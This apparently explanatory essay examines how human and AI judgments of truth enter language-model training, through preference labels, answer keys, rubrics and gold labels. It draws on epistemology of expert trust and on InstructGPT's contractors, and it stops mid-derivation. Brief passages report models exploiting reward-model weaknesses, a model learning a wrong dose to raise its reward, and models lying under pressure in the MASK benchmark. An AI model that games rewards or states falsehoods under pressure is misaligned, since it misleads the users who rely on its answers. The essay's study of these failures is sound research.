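# Whose judgment decides what counts as true in AI training data

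## Where human judgments of truth enter AI training

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next piece. In pretraining, it learns to predict trillions of words, most of them from the web. In post-training, developers turn it into an assistant by giving it good answers to imitate and then rewarding the better answers it produces. A program can often check whether an answer in mathematics or software is right. Because most other facts can't be checked this way, developers rely on many judgments by people, and increasingly by other AI models, about which texts belong in the training data and which answers count as correct.

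Labelers are people who judge, rank or write text for training or testing an AI system. Some are crowd workers paid per task, and others are physicians, lawyers or engineers. Many of them must rule on statements they have no good way to check. This raises the question of whose judgment should decide what a model learns as true, and what reason a developer has to rely on it.

### One claim, six points of entry

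The usual limit for a healthy adult is 4 grams of paracetamol (acetaminophen in the United States) a day, and following a wrong figure can cause liver failure. Human judgment can shape what a model learns about this limit through the choice of sources, written demonstrations, comparisons of answers, answer keys, scoring rubrics, and the labels that developers use to test AI judges.

A drug's dose limit appears in drug references, package leaflets, medical papers and forum posts, and some of the forum posts get it wrong. Nobody at an AI developer reads all of these texts, but staff decide which kinds of source to collect and which filters to run. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), a disclosure under the European Union's AI Act, reports more than 10 trillion tokens (word fragments) of text. The crawled pages include reference, scientific and government material,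 "filtered for quality and safety". Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), the matching document for Claude Opus 5, lists technical documentation and reference sites among the crawled sources. Neither company describes a test for whether individual statements are true. A filter that selects well-edited prose probably favours correct doses too, but only because carefully edited text tends to be carefully fact-checked.

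Post-training usually starts with demonstrations, which are example answers for the model to imitate. If a pharmacist wrote one about paracetamol, any figure she gave would go straight into training. OpenAI worked with "experienced professionals" to create data representing real-world knowledge work. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) reports that over 1,000 physicians helped curate training data for more factual health answers, but doesn't specify whether they wrote, chose or graded answers.

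Other models now write many of the demonstrations. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), a technical report on an open model from the chip maker NVIDIA, describes the process dataset by dataset. For chat, the model GLM-5 wrote several candidate replies and a reward model picked the best. For mathematics, DeepSeek models wrote the solutions. People had a smaller role. They devised conversation strategies, spot-checked translations and, at outside data vendors, helped curate search questions that take 50 to 100 searches to answer. A human judgment about paracetamol can therefore reach a new model indirectly, through the training of the older model that wrote its examples.

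A labeler can also choose between two answers written by the model. The developer uses many such choices to train a reward model, which learns to give the preferred answer the higher score, and then uses those scores to train the main model. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, crowd workers do "preference selection" alongside safety evaluation and adversarial testing. NVIDIA trained a reward model for *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) on HelpSteer3, a set of human comparisons, and on part of the votes from Arena, a public site where visitors pick the better of two models' answers. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) used the same comparisons.

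In these comparisons, labelers judge which answer is better overall. The reward models in *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), the paper behind the main dataset, learn to predict preference rankings and helpfulness scores, so the right dose counts only as far as it changed a labeler's overall judgment. If one answer gives 4 grams in a curt sentence and another gives 5 grams amid friendly, well-organised advice, a labeler who does not know the limit may well pick the friendly one. The main model can then make the problem worse. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* describes how larger and more capable models increasingly exploit weaknesses in the reward model during training, and a preference for confident, well-presented errors would be such a weakness.

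Grading against an answer key ignores style. Someone writes down an answer, such as "4 grams", and during reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) the model earns a reward when its answer matches. NVIDIA also used reference answers to clean its demonstrations. It took 95,164 mathematics problems, had an AI judge compare each model-written solution with the reference answer, and kept the 545,431 solutions that the judge marked correct. *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (Mehta and Chen, 2026) describes keys that experts wrote for questions about professional charts. Mehta and Chen work at Surge AI, a company that supplies training data. The expert answer was often a range of accepted values, and a reply that offered two alternative values scored zero. This rule stops a model from earning a reward by hedging. Applied to medicines, it might also give zero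 to the reply "4 grams, though some packages advise 3", which is more informative than the key.

Answer keys matter even for teaching a model to abstain when unsure, because to reward abstaining more than a wrong answer, a developer needs to know which answers are wrong. NVIDIA trained one version of its model to abstain when unsure, then transferred that behavior to the final version. The score on OmniScience's measure of avoiding hallucination rose from 4.8 after the demonstration stage to 78.7 at the end of the process.

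Many questions have no one-line answer. For these an expert can write a rubric, a list of criteria for an AI judge to tick off. Mehta and Chen used this reward for two of their five datasets:

reward = (c + 0.5a) / 1.5

Here c is the share of criteria that the answer meets, and a is 1 if it meets all of them and 0 otherwise. For example, a rubric for the paracetamol question might have four criteria: the answer gives the 4-gram limit, warns that cold remedies may contain the same drug, asks about liver disease, and tells the reader to get help at once after an overdose. An answer that meets three of the four earns 0.75 / 1.5 = 0.5, and one that meets all four earns 1. If the expert mistypes the limit as 5 grams, a model that gives the correct limit and meets the other three criteria earns only 0.5, and it can double its reward by learning to give the 5-gram limit instead.

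Expert rubrics seem to contain faults. AI agents audited the rubrics of GDP.pdf, a Surge AI test with questions about PDF documents, and judged 49 criteria broken. When Mehta and Chen removed those and re-graded 27 others under a clarified instruction, their trained model's score rose from 24.2% to 31.0%, and the untrained model's from 10.4% to 12.4%. An answer must meet every criterion to pass, so removing criteria was bound to raise scores. The increases are therefore no evidence that the auditors were right, but they do indicate how much scores depend on a few dozen expert-written criteria.

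*JudgmentBench* (2026) describes rubrics and preferences as the two dominant forms of supervision where answers can't be checked automatically. It leaves open whether rubrics that a model derives from reference answers are as informative as those that experts write, particularly in professions where experts dispute the reference answers. Developers have reason to hope they are, since experts are expensive. *Rubricon* (2026) used automatically generated rubrics to train a small model on 1,204 medical prompts, and kept expert-written rubrics for the final test on 500 others. The model outperformed one trained with a rival method's rubrics at every checkpoint. However, the same AI judge scored both the training and the test, so anything it tends to miss would have gone unnoticed in both.

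Human judgment also enters when developers test AI judges. A developer can compare a judge's verdicts with gold labels, which the developer treats as correct, often because researchers or experts set them. If the person who set the gold labels wrongly believes the limit is 5 grams, a judge that shares the mistake scores higher and may go on to apply it to millions of answers. In *The Consensus Trap*, Munir, Mah and colleagues (2026) reviewed 346 papers from 2020 to 2025 and found a shift from people writing labels to people checking a machine's labels. They report that people who check labels are more likely to confirm a plausible suggestion than to do the harder work of disagreeing with it.

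### What laboratories use in 2026

All six routes are in use in 2026, though the evidence is much stronger for some than for others. OpenAI and Anthropic both disclose that they select and filter sources. Anthropic confirms that it uses human preferences, and OpenAI and Meta confirm that they bring in professionals. Mehta and Chen call reinforcement learning with checkable or rubric-graded rewards "a standard stage of post-training". Their employer sells material for this stage, but NVIDIA's account of its own training supports their claim and describes tasks ranging from mathematics to office work. NVIDIA also tested its reward model against public benchmarks with established preferred answers, which is an example of the gold-label route.

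Developers of the strongest closed models publish little about who judges factual accuracy in training and how. The training section of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has a few short paragraphs on data filtering and reinforcement learning, and contains nothing on who judged the answers. Outsiders can learn that experts took part, but not what the company told them to do with claims they could not check.

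### Truth, truthfulness, honesty, support and ground truth

People who write about AI often confuse truth, truthfulness, honesty, support from a source, and ground truth. A claim is true if the world is as the claim describes. A model is truthful to the extent that its statements about the world are true, and honest to the extent that it states what it holds to be true. A source supports a claim if it contains the claim, whether or not the source is right. Ground truth means the labels that developers use to train or score a model, and those labels can be wrong.

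Suppose a clinic's leaflet misprints 4 grams as 5, and a labeler copies the error into an answer key. Three models then receive the leaflet and the question. Model A learned 5 grams in training. Model B answers 4 grams when asked neutrally, but here it is instructed to defend the leaflet. Model C always answers 4 grams.

| Model | Holds | Answers | True? | Honest? | Supported by the leaflet? | Matches the ground truth? |
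|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 g | 5 g | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| B | 4 g | 5 g | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| C | 4 g | 4 g | Yes | Yes | No | No |

Training against this key would reward A and B and penalise C, the only model with the right dose.

Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) measure honesty separately from accuracy in *The MASK Benchmark*. They ask a model about a fact three times in neutral terms, adding two indirect questions if the answer is yes or no, and treat a consistent answer as the model's belief. Then they pressure the model to say something false, for instance in a press statement, and count a statement that contradicts its belief as a lie. They score accuracy by comparing the belief with a ground truth label. Across 27 models, those that took more computation to train tended to be more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.87) and less honest (−0.60). Those models date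 from early 2025 or before, but a more accurate model can still be less honest. Anthropic found Claude Mythos 5.1 less honest under pressure than its other recent models, though its net accuracy on factual questions was higher than that of every earlier Claude model except Mythos 5.

A developer can measure honesty by comparing a model with itself, which requires no outside knowledge of paracetamol. To measure truthfulness, however, somebody has to supply the correct dose. Ren and colleagues used verifiable facts and left out disputed ones, which makes their labels likely to be right, but a person still had to decide each label. Munir and colleagues go further and argue that people manufacture ground truth through a series of choices, starting with whom to hire and how to frame the task. Reasonable people can disagree about some of their examples, such as hate speech and how safe a street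 feels. A dose limit leaves far less room for disagreement, but somebody still chose the labeler who copied the leaflet.

### Measuring agreement

Developers seldom have the truth to hand when they want to know whether their labelers are any good, so they commonly measure how often labelers agree with one another. Raw agreement is misleading when one answer dominates. If nearly every claim in a batch is true, two people who call almost everything true will agree most of the time without reading a word. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

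kappa = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Expected agreement is how often the two annotators would choose the same label if each assigned labels at random, but at their own usual rates. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means the agreement expected by chance.

Suppose two labelers each call 90 of 100 claims true, and they agree on 86. By chance, they would both choose "true" for 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 of the claims and both choose "false" for 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, so expected agreement is 0.82. Kappa is then (0.86 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.22. It is low because the labelers rarely agree on which claims are false. They disagree on 14 claims, seven in each direction, so of the ten claims that each calls false, they share three. That is a problem if they were hired to catch false claims. If each had called 50 claims true and they had still agreed on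 86, expected agreement would have been 0.5 and kappa 0.72. This is why kappas are hard to compare between batches with different mixes of true and false claims.

Krippendorff's alpha extends the idea to more than two labelers and allows for missing labels, which are common when hundreds of workers each see a small part of a dataset. It equals 1 minus the ratio of observed to expected disagreement, so 1 and 0 mean the same as they do for kappa. Many papers still report raw agreement. When Ren and colleagues labeled 150 examples by hand to check their AI judge, their labels matched its verdicts 86.4% of the time. Correcting for chance would lower that figure by an amount that depends on how common each verdict was.

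Neither measure shows how accurate the labelers are. In the example of the 100 claims, exactly one of the two labelers is right about each of the 14 disputed claims, so their average accuracy is at most 93%. It could be as low as 7% if both are wrong about the other 86. Two labelers who both look up paracetamol in the misprinted leaflet, for example, will agree on the wrong limit of 5 grams.

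## The novice/expert problem and the labeler's position

Agreement cannot show which labelers are right, so a developer needs some other reason to trust one person's judgment over another's. Socrates raises a version of this problem in Plato's *Charmides* when he asks whether a man can tell a real doctor from someone who only pretends to be one. Most philosophers now start from the version in Goldman's *Experts* (2001), in which a novice hears two apparent experts contradict each other. She has no opinion of her own on the subject, or doesn't trust her opinion enough to use it, and she lacks the time or the ability to become an expert herself. The novice/expert problem, as Goldman calls it, is whether she can still have good reason to believe one of them rather than the other.

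### What a novice can go on

The philosopher John Hardwig argued that a layperson's trust in an expert is necessarily blind. Tyler Burge and Richard Foley held that people may believe what others tell them unless they have a reason not to. Goldman replies that this default doesn't help when two experts disagree, because the novice can't believe both. He looks instead for facts about the speakers. In his example, a man sits in a parked car with his eyes closed while someone nearby describes the make and colour of each passing car. The man has some reason to believe the descriptions. He loses that reason when he opens his eyes and sees that the speaker is blindfolded and facing away from the road, even though he hasn't checked any of the descriptions.

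Goldman defines an expert as someone who has many true beliefs about a subject and the skill to answer new questions in it. Knowing slightly more than a badly misinformed public isn't enough, and neither is a reputation for expertise, which can be undeserved.

Much of what experts say is esoteric, meaning that only people with the relevant expertise can tell whether it is true. Some esoteric statements, such as "CYP2E1 oxidises paracetamol to NAPQI", are unintelligible to outsiders. Others, including most advice about doses, are in plain words that a novice can understand but still can't assess. A statement that a novice can check for herself is exoteric.

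Goldman lists five sources of evidence that might favour one expert over the other:

1. the arguments that each gives for her own view and against her rival's
2. the agreement of further experts
3. appraisals by "meta-experts", people who judge experts, including the degrees and licences that they award
4. the experts' interests and biases
5. their track records

Arguments can help a novice directly or indirectly. They help directly if she can see for herself that the premises are true and support the conclusion, but she seldom can, because most of the premises are esoteric. They help indirectly through how the debate goes. If one expert answers every objection and the other leaves several unanswered, the novice may infer that the first knows more, and so is more likely to be right, even if she can't assess any of the answers. Goldman adds that quick, smooth replies may also be a sign of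 mastery, but a far weaker one, since skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses can give them too. He cites the legal scholar Scott Brewer, who warned that an expert's manner is an especially poor guide where people pay well for a good one.

Interests are often easier to discover. Goldman cites a 1999 study of published research on new cancer drugs. It found that 38% of the studies funded by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. Some of that gap may come from companies choosing to fund studies of their more promising drugs, but a novice who knew only the funding would still have reason to discount the company-funded studies. A bias shared by a whole field is harder to spot, because every expert in it whom the novice might consult has the same bias.

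Credentials have a similar weakness. In Goldman's account, a licensing body certifies people who have mastered its methods and accept what it takes to be the basic facts, so a licence reflects agreement with the licensers and is only as reliable as their knowledge. He cites the psychologist Robyn Dawes, who argued that mental health professionals had many credentials but little demonstrated expertise.

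Goldman thinks track records may be the best of the five, but using them seems circular, because a novice would need to know the answers to esoteric questions to know how often an expert has been right about them. He answers that a statement can be esoteric at one time and exoteric at another. In 2000, hardly anyone could say whether there would be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe, New Mexico, on 22 April 2130, but anyone in the street there will be able to tell on the day. If an astronomer repeatedly gets such predictions right, people who know no astronomy can conclude that she has some special way of knowing. Luck is a poor explanation when there are many possible answers, as when a doctor picks the one medicine in thousands that cures a patient. Novices can then also trust people whom a proven expert trains or vouches for.

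### When agreement counts as evidence

It seems obvious that ten experts are better than one. Goldman asks the reader to imagine a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. A novice who has already taken the guru's opinion into account learns nothing from theirs, however many they are. To see why, let H be a claim, such as "this dose is safe", and let X and Y be two people who believe it. How far X's belief should move the novice depends on a ratio:

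P(X believes H, if H is true) / P(X believes H, if H is false)

She multiplies her odds on H by this number. If Y believes H as well, she multiplies them again by a second ratio:

P(Y believes H, if X does and H is true) / P(Y believes H, if X does and H is false)

If the novice starts at even odds and X is right 80% of the time, the first ratio is 0.8 / 0.2 = 4, so her odds become 4 to 1, a probability of 80%. A blind follower always agrees with X, whether X is right or wrong, so the second ratio is 1 / 1 and the probability stays at 80%. A follower who adopts X's opinion only 40% of the time also adds nothing if he does so equally often when X is right and when X is wrong, because the ratio is then 0.4 / 0.4. Goldman calls such a person a non-discriminating reflector.

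Y's agreement adds evidence for X's view only if Y is more likely to agree with X when X is right than when X is wrong. If Y checks X's work, accepts whatever is right and catches half of the errors, he is twice as likely to agree when X is right (1 / 0.5 = 2). His agreement then doubles the novice's odds to 8 to 1, or 89%. If Y reaches his view independently and is also right 80% of the time, the ratio is 4 and the probability rises to 94%. A small group of careful, independent thinkers can therefore outweigh a large group that follows its leaders. Goldman applies this to creationists, arguing that even if they outnumbered evolutionary biologists, their numbers would give a novice no reason to prefer them.

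Coady (2006), in *When experts disagree*, objects that Goldman's argument rests on an illegitimate assumption, which he calls the non-independence principle. Under this principle, a novice who knows that two people's opinions are wholly dependent should be moved by only one of them. Alves and Posselt, in *Desacordo e deferência a especialistas*, a Portuguese-language survey of the debate, explain the objection with a weather forecaster. Sensible people who know the forecaster's history believe whatever she predicts. They may be bad at forecasting the weather but good at judging forecasters, in which case their trust in her is a reason to believe her.

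A numerical example shows how much of Goldman's argument survives. Suppose a novice thinks the forecaster is equally likely to be good (right 90% of the time) or useless (right 50% of the time). With no other information about tomorrow, he gives her forecast of frost a 70% chance of being true. Then he learns that his neighbour follows her. If the neighbour would follow 80% of good forecasters and only 20% of useless ones, the chance that this one is good rises from 50% to 80%, and the chance of frost rises to 82%. The neighbour's agreement is therefore evidence for the forecast, even though the neighbour never questions what the forecaster says.

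So Coady is right that a follower can add evidence, but Goldman's second ratio gives the same 82%. As far as the novice can tell, the neighbour is more likely to be following the forecaster when the forecast is right (59%) than when it is wrong (30%), because right forecasts are more likely to come from good forecasters. The rule about dependent people does not hold in general, but the formula does if the novice includes his own uncertainty about the leader.

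Barnett makes much the same distinction in *Belief Dependence*. In his example, a student cheats in a logic exam by copying a classmate whose reliability he has checked. An onlooker who doesn't yet know the result of that check learns something when the two answers match, but one who already knows that the classmate passed could have predicted the match and learns nothing from it. The second onlooker's evidence comes from the check, and it would be just as good if the copier had been ill and missed the exam.

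Barnett also shows that opinions can depend on each other without any copying. In one example, millions of people who have never met judge the sex of chicks by the same method, which is right 90% of the time and which nobody misapplies. If they all call a particular chick male, the chance that it is male is 90%, the same as if only one of them had said so.

### Whether using the criteria takes expertise

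Anderson (2011), in *Democracy, Public Policy, and Lay Assessments of Scientific Testimony*, is more optimistic than Goldman. She argues that anyone with a high-school education and access to the Web can judge which scientists to believe. Her criteria are expertise, honesty and what she calls epistemic responsibility. She ranks expertise on eight levels, from laypeople through scientists in other fields to the leaders of the relevant field, with weight rising steeply for those who do active research in it. Conflicts of interest, faked data and quotations out of context count against a person's honesty. Refusing to submit work to peer review, or repeating a claim after others have publicly refuted it, counts against responsibility.

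A layperson can sometimes spot such repetition without knowing the science. In Anderson's example, someone who rejects evolution says that no transitional fossils exist. A palaeontologist lists a series of fossils running from a four-legged land animal to modern whales, and the denier repeats his claim. Anyone can see that he hasn't answered. If he had instead replied, wrongly, that two of the animals were reptiles, a layperson could not have faulted him for failing to answer.

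Anderson also advises laypeople to look for a consensus of trustworthy experts in surveys, literature reviews and statements by leading scientific bodies, and to suspend judgment where there is none. She tested this advice on climate change, using only sources near the top of a simple search. Through Wikipedia, she found a 2004 review of published papers. It reported that 75% of the papers accepted or took for granted that humans are changing the climate, 25% took no position and none rejected it.

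Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, accepts that people use such criteria and that the criteria often help. But he denies that they can give a novice's trust a foundation and so answer the sceptic, as Goldman wanted. He argues that applying each criterion properly takes expertise that the novice lacks. A novice who counts the experts on each side has to know whether they think independently. Scientists routinely rely on one another, as when a biologist accepts a statistical method she couldn't defend herself, and only someone who knows the field can tell when such reliance has become herd behaviour. A novice who looks at interests finds that climate scientists need grants and prestige, just as their critics need sponsors. Most long disputes also have experts with strong credentials on both sides. Campaigners against climate science, for example, recruited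 Frederick Seitz, a former president of the US National Academy of Sciences.

Levy compares the novice to an "epistemic trespasser", an expert who makes claims about a field outside her own. If a virologist is unreliable on the economics of lockdowns, a person with no expertise is unlikely to do better. He thinks people actually extend trust they already have, so someone who trusts a university comes to trust its professors. How well this works depends on whether they start from reliable institutions, even among people who apply the criteria with equal care.

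Levy's argument seems right about independence and mostly right about interests, but it is weaker on track records. He concedes that a person who doesn't know how ChatGPT works can tell when it breaks down, and that a mechanic's record of repairs is useful evidence. He answers that disputes a novice could settle this way don't last, so the ones that remain are those where track records don't help. That plausibly explains which disputes last, but it doesn't show that track records fail in the settled cases. A person who has seen several eclipses arrive when predicted has reason to trust astronomers, even if she knows no astronomy. Goldman never promised a method for every dispute, and he called his own conclusion "decidedly mixed". He proposed verifying a few experts and extending trust from them to others. Levy is right that each extension requires further trust, but trust that began with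 a successful prediction still rests on evidence that the guru's followers lack.

Levy also takes most of his examples from bitter public controversies, some of which companies deliberately prolonged. By contrast, national drug references largely agree on the safe dose of a common medicine. Levy himself holds that people can gain knowledge by trusting the right source, so a labeler who can consult such a reference may only need to trust it.

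Even a fully visible track record can mislead, though. In *Track Records*, Huang simulated a community of scientists trying to work out how often a biased coin lands heads. Each scientist tossed the coin once a round and could see how accurate the others' past predictions had been. In one version, the scientists ranked each other but formed their beliefs from their own tosses. In the other, they also averaged in the beliefs of those with the best records. The second community ended up less accurate, and a scientist's standing in it was a worse guide to her accuracy, because the group settled too early on the opinions of a few members. Real research is much more complex than coin-tossing, but the result suggests that anyone who wants to learn who is reliable should record people's judgments before they hear each other's.

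### A labeler compares two doses

A parent asks a chatbot how much liquid paracetamol to give a three-year-old who weighs 14 kilograms. The model writes two answers, and a labeler with no medical training has to pick the better one. The first recommends 15 milligrams per kilogram, or 210 milligrams a dose, and the second recommends 25, or 350 milligrams a dose. The usual range is 10 to 15 milligrams per kilogram, so a parent who followed the second answer would overdose the child. Both answers are polite and well organised, and neither cites a source.

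The labeler can check the exoteric parts. She can multiply 14 by 15 and by 25, and she can see whether each answer tells the parent how long to wait between doses. Both answers pass these checks. Which one is right depends on the correct number of milligrams per kilogram, which is esoteric for her.

The second answer might include the argument that small children break the drug down quickly and therefore need more per kilogram, which sounds reasonable to a labeler who can't assess it. But neither answer responds to the other, so she can't see an objection go unanswered or apply Anderson's test for empty repetition. The inference Goldman describes, from a better performance to greater expertise, also fails when one model wrote both answers, because there is only one "expert" and the doses differ because of chance in how the model generates text.

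The same fact makes agreement among the model's answers weaker evidence that they are correct. If the labeler asked for ten more answers and nine gave 15 milligrams, she would learn which dose the model usually gives, which is useful if the model is usually right. Once she knows the usual dose, more answers are no further evidence that it is correct, just as more people using Barnett's method for sexing chicks would not show that the method works.

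No meta-expert has appraised either answer, and neither comes from a licensed professional. A model can produce the words "as a paediatric pharmacist" as easily as any others. Nobody profits from the higher dose in particular, so the labeler can't discount one answer because it serves someone's interest. The closest thing to an interest is that training rewards answers labelers like, but this encourages a pleasing manner in both answers equally, so it gives her no reason to choose between them.

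The labeler also has no track record to go on, having seen the answer once and never learned what happened to the child. Even the parent might learn little, since most fevers pass whatever the dose, and liver damage from repeated overdoses can take days to show. Researchers can compare doses across many patients in a trial, but it takes training to read the results, whereas anyone can check an eclipse prediction by looking up on the day.

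The labeler is left with fluency, the sign Goldman trusted least. A human expert needs effort to fake it, but language models write wrong doses in much the same confident prose as right ones. The ratio of P(fluent, if the dose is right) to P(fluent, if it is wrong) is therefore probably close to 1, and at a ratio of 1 fluency is no evidence that the dose is right. Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, argues that AI systems lack the signs by which people notice that a human expert is failing, such as hesitation and self-doubt. Chatbots sometimes add that they may be wrong, but a labeler can't tell whether an error is more likely when they do. Preference training may lower the ratio further, because it rewards a good manner on a large scale, and Brewer thought manner least trustworthy under that condition.

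A labeler who is free to search the Web is better off. Anderson's criteria for judging people require a name to look up, and these answers have none. But Anderson's advice about consensus still applies, because it concerns the claim itself. If the labeler finds the same dose in two national drug references, she has good reason to choose the first answer. She is then relying on the publishers of the references and the search engine that ranked them, rather than judging the answers as rival experts.

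### The developer has to choose the labelers

The developer is also a novice. Its staff know machine learning but mostly don't know paediatrics, and they have to decide whose labels to train on. If one labeler prefers 15 milligrams and another prefers 25, the staff can't judge the dose themselves, so they also face Goldman's problem when choosing between the labelers.

The people doing the hiring are better placed than the labeler in some respects, because they know whom they have hired. They can check a pharmacist's licence, which means trusting the body that issued it. They must also pick the right licence, which raises Levy's worry about trespassing. A cardiologist is a real expert but may seldom prescribe for toddlers, and it takes some medical knowledge to see that this matters. Anderson's ladder would rank a prize-winning pharmacologist above a children's ward pharmacist, which makes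 more sense for disputed science than for everyday doses.

The developer can also see labelers' interests, since it creates many of them. A labeler paid per task earns more by deciding quickly. One who fears losing the work has a reason to give whatever label she thinks the developer expects. If the developer's staff ask labelers to explain their choices, the staff, like the labelers before them, get arguments they can't assess.

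Agreement is an unreliable check when labelers can't judge the dose, because they may all fall back on the same fluent answer. Their agreement would then be high and would look like competence. They needn't confer for this to happen, because a shared habit is enough, as it was for the people sexing chicks. A majority vote doesn't correct the errors they share. Labelers who review a machine's suggestions can be worse still, because they tend to confirm plausible ones, as Munir and colleagues reported. To the extent that they confirm wrong suggestions as readily as right ones, they are non-discriminating reflectors of the machine, and a second or third reviewer of the same kind adds nothing.

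A developer can measure labelers' track records by hiding questions with established answers among the ordinary ones, but somebody has to establish those answers. If a panel of doctors does it, the developer has to choose the panel, which again requires deciding whom to trust.

A developer can end the regress by trusting some outside body, such as the publisher of a national drug reference, and grading labelers against it. It could also use Goldman's eclipse method and have specialists predict results it can check later, such as the outcome of a clinical trial due next month. Staff with no medical training could then read the outcome in the trial's published summary and see who was right. To keep the records informative, each specialist would have to answer before seeing the others' predictions. But forecasting trials and knowing doses are different skills, so a good record in one is only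 indirect evidence of the other.

Levy concludes that philosophers have little useful advice to give novices. He would rather change novices' surroundings so that the signs of trustworthiness they see better match actual reliability. For the general public, this is a vast political task. A labeler's surroundings are much easier to change because the developer decides almost everything about them, including whether the labeler sees a source beside each answer and whether anyone asks her to judge the dose at all.

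## InstructGPT: forty contractors asked to judge truthfulness

In 2022 OpenAI published an unusually full account of the people whose judgments had shaped InstructGPT, the predecessor of ChatGPT. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues describe how OpenAI made an assistant out of GPT-3, which had learned to continue text from the Web and often made things up. Labelers wrote example answers to about 13,000 prompts and ranked the model's answers to about 33,000. OpenAI trained a reward model on the rankings and used its scores to train the main model on about 31,000 prompts.

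### Who the labelers were

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Upwork, a freelancing site, and Scale AI, a company that supplies labeled data. Of the nineteen who answered an anonymous survey, seven had a master's degree, ten had an undergraduate degree, two had finished high school, and none had a doctorate. Most respondents were under 35, and the largest national groups were Filipino, Bangladeshi and American. More doctorates might not have helped much, since a doctorate covers one field and the prompts from OpenAI's customers could be about anything.

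Candidates took a four-part screening test. They flagged sensitive text, ranked several answers by overall quality, wrote replies to delicate prompts, and said which topics or cultural groups they felt able to judge for sensitive speech. The researchers had labeled the first two parts themselves. They set soft cutoffs of about 75% agreement with those labels and an average score of 6 out of 7 for the written replies.

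No part of the test directly measured factual knowledge. Factual errors mattered only in the ranking task, which was scored against the researchers' own rankings, so a candidate could have lost marks for noticing a mistake the researchers had missed. Goldman's point about licences applies here too, since passing showed that a candidate agreed with the people who set the test. That may be roughly what OpenAI wanted for sensitive speech, but in chemistry or tax law such agreement is useful only if the researchers know the subject.

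### What "truthful" meant

For the final evaluation, OpenAI asked labelers to check that answers were helpful, truthful and harmless. Its instructions defined a truthful answer as one that "contains accurate information, and doesn't mislead the user". For example, a summary should not add details missing from the original, and an answer should not promote conspiracy theories. In another example from the instructions, a user asks, "Why did Hillary Clinton go to jail?" The reply "It's not totally clear" would be untruthful, because Clinton has never served time in prison and a truthful answer has to reject the premise.

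It's a good example of how a vague answer can mislead, but it's an easy one, since most labelers would already know the answer and the rest could find it in a minute. The definition is less useful to someone comparing two doses of a medicine, because it describes what to look for but not how to find it. OpenAI generally told labelers to skip items that they lacked the expertise to judge. That rule is sensible, but it depends on labelers noticing when they lack expertise. They would notice with a question in Hungarian, but may not realize that "Give 25 milligrams per kilogram" takes expertise to judge, because it is in plain English.

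While labelers were producing the training data, OpenAI told them to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness. In the final evaluations, it told them to put truthfulness and harmlessness first, "since this is what we really care about". Ouyang and colleagues explain that using this order in training would have raised hard design questions, particularly about when a model should refuse a request. Different uses carry different risks, and a model that learns to refuse some requests may also refuse innocent ones.

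When a labeler knows that an answer is false, she will often judge it unhelpful for that reason, so it hardly matters whether helpfulness or truthfulness comes first. But when she doesn't know, she sees only that one answer is fuller and clearer than the other, and an instruction to put helpfulness first gives her a reason not to check whether it is true. Even in the final evaluation, labelers were to rank an answer higher if it was much more helpful and only slightly less truthful, unless the subject was high-stakes, such as medical or legal advice.

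### What 72.6% agreement can show

The labelers who produced the training data agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, give or take 1.5 points. OpenAI also hired a second group from the same suppliers, gave them no screening test, and kept their labels out of the training data. These held-out labelers agreed with one another 77.3% of the time.

These figures show that the labelers weren't choosing at random. If each answer in a pair is equally likely to win and there are no ties, two people will agree half the time by chance, which makes kappa about 0.45 for the first group and 0.55 for the second. The held-out labelers also preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 about as often as the training labelers did, so the model had not simply learned the preferences of one small team. The unscreened group agreed more than the screened one, so screening was evidently not necessary for this level of agreement.

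The figures are much weaker evidence of accuracy, because people can make the same mistake. Even if the labelers had judged every comparison on accuracy alone, 72.6% agreement would have shown only that their average accuracy was at most 86.3%.

Open factual questions made up 12.4% of the prompts used for the reward model, while 45.6% asked the model to generate text such as stories. The overall agreement rate of 72.6% therefore doesn't show that the labelers agreed about facts. With the same mix of prompts, the rate would be the same if they agreed on only half of the open questions, no better than chance, and on 75.8% of everything else.

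Some of the disagreement probably comes from people not having firm preferences. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of how assistants use stored information about a user, ten participants repeated some of their comparisons after three days and made the same choice in only 68.0% of 75 cases. The 72.6% agreement between different people looks fairly good by comparison.

People seem to agree more when the question is narrower. For *Truth in Contrast* (2026), two people with access to the Web judged whether each of 109 claims in machine-written English biographies was correct. They agreed on 88.1% of the claims, with a kappa of 0.73. The sample was small and both judges were authors of the paper, so the comparison with OpenAI's contractors is loose. But they could look up each specific claim, whereas a labeler who ranks whole answers has to weigh accuracy against tone, length and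 other qualities.

For most of its training data, OpenAI had only one contractor label each comparison, which Ouyang and colleagues attribute to cost. OpenAI therefore could not have used disagreement between contractors to find doubtful items in that data.

### The loss contains no term for truth

Labelers ranked between four and nine answers to each prompt, and OpenAI broke each ranking into pairs. The reward model gives every answer a score, r. For each pair, training adjusts the reward model to reduce this quantity, called the loss:

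loss = −log σ(r_preferred − r_other)

Here log is the natural logarithm, and σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)) turns the gap between the scores into the model's estimate of the probability that a labeler would choose the answer this labeler chose. If the preferred answer scores 2 points higher than the other, the probability is 0.88 and the loss is 0.13. If it scores 2 points lower, the probability is 0.12 and the loss is 2.13. Training therefore raises the score of whichever answer the labeler chose relative to the other.

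The loss calculation uses the prompt, the two answers and the labeler's choice. It has no term for whether either answer is true, so truth can affect the loss only by affecting the labeler's choice.

Suppose labelers compare a confident false answer with a hesitant true one, and 60% choose the false one. Let d be the false answer's score minus the true answer's score. The average loss is then:

−0.6 log σ(d) − 0.4 log σ(−d)

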